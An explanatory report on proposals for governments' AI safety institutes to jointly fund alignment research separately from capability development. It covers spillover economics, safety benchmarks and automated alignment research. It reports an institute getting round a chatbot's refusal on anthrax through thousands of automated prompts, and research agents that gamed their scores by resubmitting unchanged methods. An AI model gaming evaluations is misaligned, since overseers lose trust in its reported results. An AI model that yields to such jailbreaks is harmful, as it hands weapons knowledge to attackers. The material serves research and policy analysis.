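# Proposals for an international coalition of AI safety institutes to fund alignment research separately from capability development

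## What is being proposed, and what are AI safety institutes?

Several proposals would have governments jointly fund research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend, and place that research in a body that does not build more capable AI. The governments would act through their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced AI systems, or through a new organisation of their own. No such coalition exists in full, but there is a network of institutes that compare testing methods, one joint fund that gives grants to outside researchers, and a handful of more ambitious draft proposals from academics, a research institute and an AI company.

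The proposals depend on a distinction between alignment research and capability research. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than today's. For example, a project might have two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than either of them, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. If the method works, people could use it to supervise systems that outperform them at the task. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply, for example by finding a way to reach the same score on programming problems with half the computing power. The distinction is based on purpose, but a single result can serve both purposes, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product.

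A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label when better ones appear. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. Engineers measure the total for a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication, and the largest runs take more than 10^25 of them. Alignment researchers need compute to experiment on large models, and people who want to limit capability work usually propose capping it.

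### What the institutes do

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and does or funds safety research. The first ones were set up around the time of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. By mid-2024, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Singapore had institutes, and the European Union had an AI office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Advancing AI safety requires international collaboration. Here's what should happen next*. Australia, Canada, China, France and India have also formed similar bodies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express.

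Much of the institutes' work is testing. The same report describes four experts at the British institute asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The institute passes such findings to the company concerned, which then tries to fix the problem. Its staff of roughly 100 have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. Institutes also do their own research and help to write technical standards. The UK's AI Security Institute has a grants programme too, which is relevant because a joint fund needs people who know how to fund outside researchers.

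This testing depends on access to the models, which is not guaranteed. The British institute sees models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts press reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The following month the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". An international body for alignment research would have the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because researchers who want to change how a model behaves need more from its developer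 than testers do.

### New names and new mandates

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, tied the new name to risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, though Kyle insisted its work "won't change".

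Kyle's written statement to Parliament ten days later suggests that "security" includes alignment, which a narrower reading would leave out because a misaligned system can do harm with no criminal behind it. In the text on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, he cited a warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and called the institute critical to dealing with these risks. In July 2026 the government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British state, as part of the reorganisation set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, the institute's mission is now to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to "develop and test mitigations". Alignment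 research fits under that last phrase, though the mission does not use the word "alignment".

The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has changed its name twice, and its mandate has changed sharply. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists its new tasks. The centre was to be industry's main contact in government, help companies develop voluntary standards, test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assess adversaries' AI systems. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is hard to reconcile with any international agreement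 to limit capability work.

The second change came in the autumn of 2026. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on 29 September making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new acronym distinguishes the centre from the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which also goes by CAISI. In texts from mid-2025 to autumn 2026, "CAISI" can mean either body.

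Neither version of the American centre's task list includes alignment research. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as the adoption of AI in the US economy, an international climate that favours American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. The centre touches on related questions (its research blog has a post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations), but funding alignment research as part of a coalition would fall outside its published mandate.

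The proposal would also ask a small and unsettled organisation, the US centre for AI safety, to help fund alignment research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. The centre then had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

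The Associated Press estimates that the American allocation is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. The New York Times puts the UK government's backing for the institute at £360 million (about $480 million). That is therefore presumably a total over several years, and comparing it directly with the American $10 million exaggerates the gap. The gap is still wide, and it is growing. In October 2026 the UK government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about $160 million at the same exchange rate, or sixteen years of the American allocation.

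### The international Network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. That November, the institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. China and India, which have their own institutes, were not among them.

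The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) has four priorities:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems, with members sharing the most relevant results;
- testing, which covers common best practices and possibly joint exercises;
- guidance, meaning shared approaches to matters such as the interpretation of test results;
- inclusion of countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

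The phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" qualifies each of the four, so the members committed themselves to very little. The word "alignment" can also mislead in these documents. When the founders wrote of "technical alignment" on research and testing, they meant agreement among the institutes, not the behaviour of AI systems.

Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the Network's first joint test, which covered only one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and its "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are false statements about material that the user has supplied. The main lesson, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, was that small differences in test setup can affect the results. The institutes intended the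 exercise as a pilot for broader ones before the Paris summit of February 2025. It shows that institutes can work together on one technical task, which gives advocates of a coalition some support, but running a shared test is far easier than running a shared research programme.

At that first meeting, governments and charities pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, according to NIST and TIME. Synthetic content is text, images, sound and video generated by AI systems, and the worries about it include fraud and sexual imagery of children. The research agenda covered how robust current methods of labelling and tracing such material are, and how developers can stop models from producing the harmful kind. Little of this bears on whether a highly capable system will do what its users intend, so the pledges are not a precedent for funding alignment research.

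NIST lists pledges of $3.8 million from the US development agency, USAID; $1.42 million a year from Australia; $1.8 million a year for four years from South Korea; $3 million from the Knight Foundation; $1 million from the AI Safety Fund, a non-profit supported by AI developers and philanthropists; and $250,000 from the Omidyar Network. The total is about $11.3 million counting one year from Australia and South Korea, or about $16.7 million with all four South Korean years. USAID's share also covered capacity building and the deployment of AI in the countries where the agency worked, so not all of it was for synthetic content. The donors shared a research agenda but did not pool their money. Australia was to spend its share through its national science agency and South Korea through its own institute's programme.

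In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the body the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirms the new name and states that the United Kingdom is coordinator and the ten members are the same. The name fits the Network's work, such as the points of consensus on automated tests of AI models that it published in February 2026. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American centre said it wanted the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

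The Network's first full guidance document followed in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how independent testers can define what a test should measure, choose existing benchmarks, get a model's best performance, and debug the results. It mostly covers capability tests. It does not cover propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and are the tests closest to alignment. A capability test can show that a model is able to deceive its user, but not how likely it is to do so. The members may address propensity in later guidance. Their next priority, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), is testing AI agents, which are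 systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

The Network appears to have no common budget and no laboratory. Its published accounts from 2024 to 2026 describe meetings, joint tests and guidance, but mention neither. Getting the institutes to fund alignment research together would require adding the funding and reversing a shift from "safety" towards measurement.

### Three degrees of separation

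The proposals differ on how separate alignment research should be from capability research. The mildest arrangement separates only the budgets. Funders reserve money for alignment, but the researchers who receive it may work in the same university department or company as people who build more capable models. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK institute, works this way. It requires little from governments beyond money and some care in choosing grants.

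Separation by institution goes further, by creating a body with its own staff and compute that does only alignment research, so that nobody there has a capability target to meet. Lewis Ho and colleagues outlined such a body in 2023, called the AI Safety Project. It would need access to frontier models, which companies own, and it would leave those companies free to continue their work as before.

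Separation by restraint adds limits on capability work. The reasoning is that even fully funded and staffed alignment research can come too late if capabilities advance faster. Examples include an agreement drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and a proposal OpenAI made in September 2026. Restraint is the most demanding form of separation for members, because each must trust or be able to check that the others are holding back too.

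| Proposal | Origin | Form | Separation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute and partners | Joint fund for outside researchers | Budget |
| AI Safety Project | Ho and colleagues | Joint laboratory | Institution |
| Draft international agreement | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Agreement between states | Restraint |
| Proposal of September 2026 | OpenAI | Company's policy proposal | Restraint |

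Governments could combine these proposals, for instance by funding a joint laboratory and capping the compute used in training runs. But the proposals come from different authors with different aims, and no known document combines a coalition of safety institutes, common funding for alignment and limits on capability work. Other plans for international AI bodies fall outside this group of proposals. In October 2026, around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a registry of serious incidents, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), from the news agency Report. That body would supervise AI developers, and its reported tasks do not include funding alignment research.

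## Can alignment research advance without advancing capabilities?

The case for funding alignment research separately has four premises:

1. AI capabilities are advancing faster than the methods for aligning the systems that have them.
2. What matters is which arrives first: systems capable of great harm, or methods that reliably keep such systems to what people intend.
3. Some research advances alignment much more than it advances capabilities.
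4. Funders can therefore change the order of arrival by choosing what to pay for.

The argument is a special case of differential technological development, the idea that societies should speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002 and applied it to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to Wikipedia's *Differential technological development*. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a principle for governments and other funders. They cite governments' preference for low-emission technologies over dirtier ones as a precedent, and argue that the same approach could reduce risks other than climate change.

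The precedent fits AI imperfectly because a better alignment method can make an AI model more useful, including to people who want to build a stronger one, whereas a better solar panel does not help a coal plant burn coal. A joint fund would also carry out only half of the principle, since it would speed up alignment research without slowing capability development.

### Is alignment falling behind?

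Alignment and capability progress have no common unit, so the claim that capabilities are outrunning alignment rests mostly on an argument about feedback. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that capability researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers cannot safely deploy a model to find out whether it will take a harmful action. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised a similar worry in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), asking how alignment can keep up now that its models contribute to the development of their successors.

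Alignment also has no single point of completion, so it cannot simply arrive before or after advanced capabilities. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI agents helps people check the next, more capable one. A fund that got alignment ahead of capabilities for one generation would have to keep it ahead for each generation that followed.

### What a little spillover costs

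Most alignment results probably have some spillover into capabilities, so a funder has to decide how much to tolerate. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme produces 100 units of alignment progress and, with 10% spillover, 10 units of capability progress. If frontier capabilities advance by 10,000 units a year, the programme brings a given capability forward by 10/10,000 of a year, or about nine hours.

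If the alignment field makes 1,000 units a year, the same programme adds 10%, or about five weeks' progress, which is roughly a hundred times as long as nine hours.

More generally, suppose the programme produces P units of alignment work with a spillover share of s, while the alignment field produces A units a year and the frontier produces C units of capability work a year. The programme brings alignment forward by P/A years and capabilities by sP/C years. These are equal when s = C/A, which is 10 in this example, so each unit of alignment work would have to bring ten units of capability work before the programme did more harm than good. The formula also implies, somewhat oddly, that a given amount of spillover matters less the more capability work outweighs alignment work. Some safety researchers conclude that their effect on capabilities is negligible.

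The calculation holds only if spillover stays in proportion to the programme, which it doesn't when every developer adopts a result. Suppose one of the programme's methods makes all frontier research 10% more productive. The frontier gains an extra 1,000 units in a year, which brings capabilities forward by about five weeks and cancels the programme's whole benefit. The gain recurs each year, so the loss over five years is about six months, and a fund would do no better than break even if one programme in five produced such a result. Even a 1% improvement would bring capabilities forward by more than three and a half days a year, ten times the original estimate. A funder can therefore mostly ignore spillover from an average project, but should worry a lot about the rare project whose results every developer adopts.

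### How alignment work made chatbots usable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known result that everybody copied. A language model fresh from its first training, on a huge mass of text, only predicts how a text continues. If a user asks it a question, it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Alignment researchers wanted a way to teach a model goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Most people cannot define a helpful answer precisely, but they can usually recognise one, and RLHF makes use of this:

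1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and human raters choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It can then give a score to any answer, including answers that no rater has seen.
3. The developer trains the original model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

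Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does what alignment researchers wanted, at least for ordinary requests, and it also turns a text predictor into a product. The model answers the question, keeps to the format the user asked for and declines some harmful requests. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and other developers used it for their own chatbots. Most of these chatbots' knowledge came from earlier training, but RLHF made it available to people who would never have learned how to get it from a text predictor. That made the models easier to sell, and much of the spillover into capabilities came from the resulting revenue and investment, which helped pay for larger models.

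It is unclear how much this work advanced capabilities. Any company that wanted to sell a chatbot had a strong reason to look for something like RLHF, and might have found it a year or two later. In that case, the alignment researchers only made it arrive a little sooner, and they gained a practical way to train models to refuse harmful requests. Otherwise, their work may have sped up the whole industry. Either way, the 10% in the worked example would have been a poor forecast for this project.

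### Do safety scores just track capability?

RLHF rewards answers that people prefer, and people prefer competent answers, so a model that scores better on "alignment with human preferences" may simply be more competent. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this problem in several kinds of safety research. They collected the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models (models without the chat training) on twelve capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. As each model's capability score, they used the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varied most between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

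Ren and colleagues then ranked the chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. They treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average.

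| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
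| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Scores on tests of ethical knowledge rose with capability, while scores on tests of how a model tends to behave often did not. Whether a benchmark tracked capability could also depend on the metric. For example, a model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy across language models because it also reflects accuracy. A measure of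 calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

These results are only indirect evidence about spillover, the effect of safety research on capability. They show how safety scores change as models become more capable. A high correlation suggests that scaling will probably raise the score anyway, so paying for research to improve it may waste money. It does not show that work on TruthfulQA made any model more capable. A low correlation does not rule out spillover either, since resistance to jailbreaks, for example, is a selling point.

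Ren and colleagues' verdict on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, seems their weakest. They judged the field partly by QuALITY, a set of reading questions. But a researcher who uses those questions to test debate holds the models constant and checks whether a judge does better with the debate than without it. Ren and colleagues reply that norms like holding the models constant tend to erode once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a fair warning, but it concerns how people use benchmarks, not whether debate works.

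The models in that study are now old. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same property rank models in the same order. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often tracked capability more closely than they tracked one another. For example, the accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so models that did well on one kind of refusal test tended to do badly on the other, and capability did not explain this pattern. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

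Scores on tests of behaviour are mostly only weakly linked to capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *Safetywashing*, distinguishes lying from being wrong. It found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how prone models are to unsafe behaviour when they act as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most prone to unsafe behaviour, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly capable, was much less prone to it.

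*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 22 models, using two tests of knowledge to measure capability. The more knowledgeable models completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 in an expanded panel of 40 models, so it does not justify concluding that capability makes models more dangerous in this respect. Models with similar knowledge scores but different developers also differed in safety, which is a more useful finding for funders. Wang and colleagues caution that this is not causal evidence, but it is what one would expect if developers' training choices affect behaviour and capability does not fully determine it.

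Together, these tests support the premise that alignment funding can produce results that scaling alone will not. None of them measures spillover into capabilities, which would require applying an alignment method to a model, checking whether its capabilities improved, and tracking who adopted the method and how they used it.

### When AI systems do the alignment research

AI agents have begun to do alignment research, so the argument for separation can rely less on its assumption that progress comes from people whom a fund can pay. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, a problem that resembles humans supervising smarter machines. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.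 Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, two of whom were also involved in that work, extended the approach to ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. They first titled their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then changed it to the more modest *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which is closer to what they found.

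For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could not see the test questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model. A separate program scored each method on three to five safety benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

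(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

The final score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's results on tests of college-level knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

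That comparison favored the agents. The researchers submitted one idea and could not improve it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the two results as directly comparable. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in case random variation produced a higher score. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

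In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had used around 2,400 training examples to raise the model's score to 65% in an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The result is striking for so little data, but the early version had already had some alignment-relevant training, and the audit covered only the failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether any of the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

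The study also doesn't measure spillover into capabilities. Its capability check rejected methods that made a model worse but would not have flagged methods that made it better. A fund could fix this with little extra work by asking researchers to report capability gains as well as losses, most obviously in instruction-following.

If better models do more of the research, alignment progress is no longer fixed at 1,000 units a year, as in the worked example, but rises with capability. Faster capability progress then does not necessarily leave alignment further behind. The outcome depends on whether the models speed up alignment research or capability research more. Little in the agents' set-up is specific to safety, and a developer could presumably replace the safety benchmarks with capability ones. Chen and colleagues themselves expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability,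 because the harder failures may only show up in tasks that last for days, so each experiment on them would also take days.

Bowkis and colleagues raise a deeper objection. Many important alignment questions have no known answer to check against, such as whether results from experiments on weak models apply to a strong one. Human judgement is systematically flawed on these questions, so agents that learn from human approval will learn to make the mistakes that people fail to notice. Because the agents share the same training, their work may also share hidden errors, and a hundred studies that agree could be much weaker evidence than they appear. The result could be a confident but wrong declaration that a model is safe, even if the agents have no harmful intent.

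Chen and colleagues answer that their setting avoids the problem because fixes are tested against benchmarks chosen in advance. Their answer seems right for the ten failures, but it doesn't cover the research that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most.

Automation therefore changes what a separate fund should pay for. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise against without gaming them. If they are right, a coalition of safety institutes is better placed than it might seem, because the institutes already test AI systems.

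### Does alignment work need the most capable models?

A university or a public fund can do most alignment research alone if small models are good enough for it. Otherwise, researchers depend on the companies that build frontier models, which makes it harder to keep alignment research separate from capability development.

Small models are useful partly because experiments on them cost less. A team that can run a trial in 30 minutes on one chip can try hundreds of ideas, which nobody could afford on a frontier model. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found on small models also held up on larger ones. But those were only 4.7 times the size, still far from the frontier, so the result is encouraging only for modest increases in scale.

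One reason to use large models in alignment research is that small ones barely show some failures. Sycophancy grew worse with capability in Ren and colleagues' data, and Chen and colleagues note that a failure may be too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built a test for it. Methods developed on small models can also fail to transfer to large ones. Wen and colleagues took one of their agents' better ideas, developed on a model with four billion parameters, and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they implemented it badly, because they tried only one simple way of eliciting the model's judgements, so this one failed attempt doesn't prove that such methods cannot scale.

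Small models seem adequate for finding alignment methods but not for confirming that they work, because someone has to test the methods on the systems that could do harm. An outside body could not have run the trial on the early version of Opus 4.8 without Anthropic's cooperation, and getting such access is one of the main problems in designing a joint body. Automated research also depends on frontier developers, because the best research assistants are frontier models, though an ordinary paid account may be enough for that purpose.

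None of this shows that an alignment body has to build frontier models. Every experiment described here needed access to a model, sometimes very deep access, but a body can have that access without training a stronger model. This matters for separating alignment research from capability development, because a laboratory that built its own frontier model would be doing capability research regardless of its charter.

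### Which kinds of research spill over most?

A fund can limit spillover partly through its choice of topics. Nobody has measured spillover by research area, so the order below, from least spillover to most, is a judgement. It doesn't show which topics rival states could safely share, because that also depends on secrecy.

Theoretical alignment research probably advances capabilities the least. For example, Bowkis and colleagues consider how to combine many pieces of safety evidence that may share the same hidden error to be an open problem. A solution would help people decide whether to trust a model, but a developer could not use it directly to train one. Theory about how training works is an exception, because it might show developers how to train models more efficiently.

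Evaluations differ widely in how much they help capability research. A test of whether a model lies under pressure can reveal a problem, and fixing it need not make the model more capable. But a hard new programming test gives capability researchers a target, and automated researchers make any good target more valuable. A fund could follow Ren and colleagues' advice and require grantees to report how closely each new safety benchmark correlates with capability, which would at least show whether the benchmark measures something other than capability.

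Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the hardest area to classify. *Safetywashing* left it out because it had no well-established benchmarks. Much of the work is descriptive and probably has little effect on how anyone trains models. But one of Wen and colleagues' agents searched the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that distinguishes true statements from false ones, used it to choose better training examples, and scored 0.93 with a method built around that step. Interpretability techniques can evidently be used to improve models. The average spillover into capabilities is probably low, with occasional large exceptions.

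Training methods carry the most risk of advancing capabilities because developers can use them directly. RLHF was one such method. Weak-to-strong training could be another, since developers who lack expert-checked answers would like to get more out of a strong model with poor supervision. Its uses may also extend beyond chat, as Wen and colleagues tested their methods on checking mathematics and code too. Narrower fixes are generally safer, but they can still be lucrative. For example, making an agent ignore malicious instructions hidden in a web page improves its alignment and might also make a bank more willing to buy it.

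## Why fund alignment research jointly, and what has the first joint fund done?

A state that pays for alignment research gets only part of the benefit. If a British grant produces a method that stops AI agents from deceiving their users, people in France and Japan are safer too, though their governments paid nothing. Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce the amount left for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Street lighting is the usual example. Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Security Institute, has called alignment research "a global public good", according to City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic*.

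Published alignment research fits the description of a public good well because any number of developers can use the same method, whereas a company can keep an unpublished method to itself. But only a few companies build frontier models, so a state that hosts none of them benefits even from published research only if foreign developers use it.

### Ten states and a £1 contribution

Public goods encourage free-riding, which means enjoying the benefit while others pay. Suppose ten states can each put £1 into alignment research, and every £1 spent brings each of the ten £0.30 of benefit, whoever spent it. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how to price a safer AI system. A state that pays alone gets £0.30 back and loses £0.70. If all ten pay, each gets £3 back and is £2 better off.

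| States that pay £1 | Net gain of each state that pays | Gain of each state that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −£0.70 | £0.30 |
| 3 | −£0.10 | £0.90 |
| 4 | £0.20 | £1.20 |
| 9 | £1.70 | £2.70 |
| 10 | £2.00 | – |

A state that expects the other nine to pay does better by keeping its money, since it then gains £2.70 instead of £2. The same is true however many others pay, because a state's own £1 brings it only £0.30. If every state reasons this way, none pays and each misses out on £2.

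An agreement can fix this by making each payment depend on the others. If nobody pays unless all ten do, a state that refuses loses £2, because the whole fund collapses. But any one government can then block the fund. A lower threshold is easier to reach. Four states are enough to make the fund worthwhile for its members, and if they agree to stop paying as soon as one leaves, none of them gains by leaving. But the fund would be less than half its possible size, and the six states outside it would each gain £1.20 without paying, compared with £0.20 for each member.

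Real states also differ in how much they stand to gain. A state that expects more than £1 of benefit from each £1 it spends will pay regardless of what the others do. The British government seems to have reasoned partly this way when it set up the first joint fund. In *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it argued that alignment would remove a barrier to AI adoption and maintain "Britain's competitive edge". A philanthropist who cares equally about people in all ten states would count the full £3 of benefit and so would pay without an agreement.

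### Would developers pay for it anyway?

The case for public money is weaker if companies will fund the research themselves, and they have commercial reasons to. Few businesses would let an AI agent make payments if it might ignore its instructions. RLHF, the method that made chatbots usable, was alignment research that earned back many times its cost. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says that it invests heavily in alignment and that companies like itself are in a unique position to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute.

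Companies have the strongest commercial motive to fix failures that customers notice and dislike. They have much less motive to prevent harm to people who aren't customers, and they can even profit from a failure, since a chatbot that flatters its users may sell better than one that doesn't. They also have little reason to pay for research that might show their next model is too dangerous to build.

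OpenAI concedes that companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research, and says outside teams should explore theoretical ideas that may not fit any one company's plans. It also wants outsiders to do work that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working on more capable systems. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the British institute, is more critical. He told TIME in 2024 that economic pressure makes it hard for companies to put safety first even if they want to (*Geoffrey Irving*).

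Neither source is neutral, since OpenAI was announcing a donation and Irving was explaining why he had left industry. But they agree that companies will leave some useful alignment research undone, and the argument for a public fund requires only that. It also suggests that the fund should concentrate on theory, unfashionable methods and testing companies' claims, and leave companies to improve current products.

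### Does public money displace private money?

A developer that planned to spend £1 million on a problem might drop the project once a public fund covers it. The public would then have paid for research that was going to happen anyway.

In the ten-state example, if companies cut their own spending by 50p for every public £1, the return to each state when all ten pay falls from £3 to £1.50, which is still more than the £1 it pays in. The states make a loss only if companies cut more than about 67p. A coalition of four has much less margin because each member's return starts at only £1.20, so a cut of just 17p would eliminate the gain.

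Nobody seems to have measured whether joint funding displaces other spending on alignment research, so the evidence is indirect. Companies have put money into the British fund since its launch, the opposite of what we would expect if it were displacing their spending. But a company could give to a public fund and trim its own alignment team without outsiders knowing. A joint fund can also displace spending by charities and other public bodies. Some of the British fund's backers already paid for AI safety research (one, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has its own programme) and might have supported some of the same people without a joint fund. The fund's total is therefore an upper limit on how much new money it has brought to the field.

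A funder can at least ask applicants whether their research would go ahead without the grant. The AI Security Institute runs a smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund, for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the institute's *Grants* page. The joint fund's published criteria contain no such test. Adding one would be easy, though applicants have an obvious reason to say their work depends on the grant.

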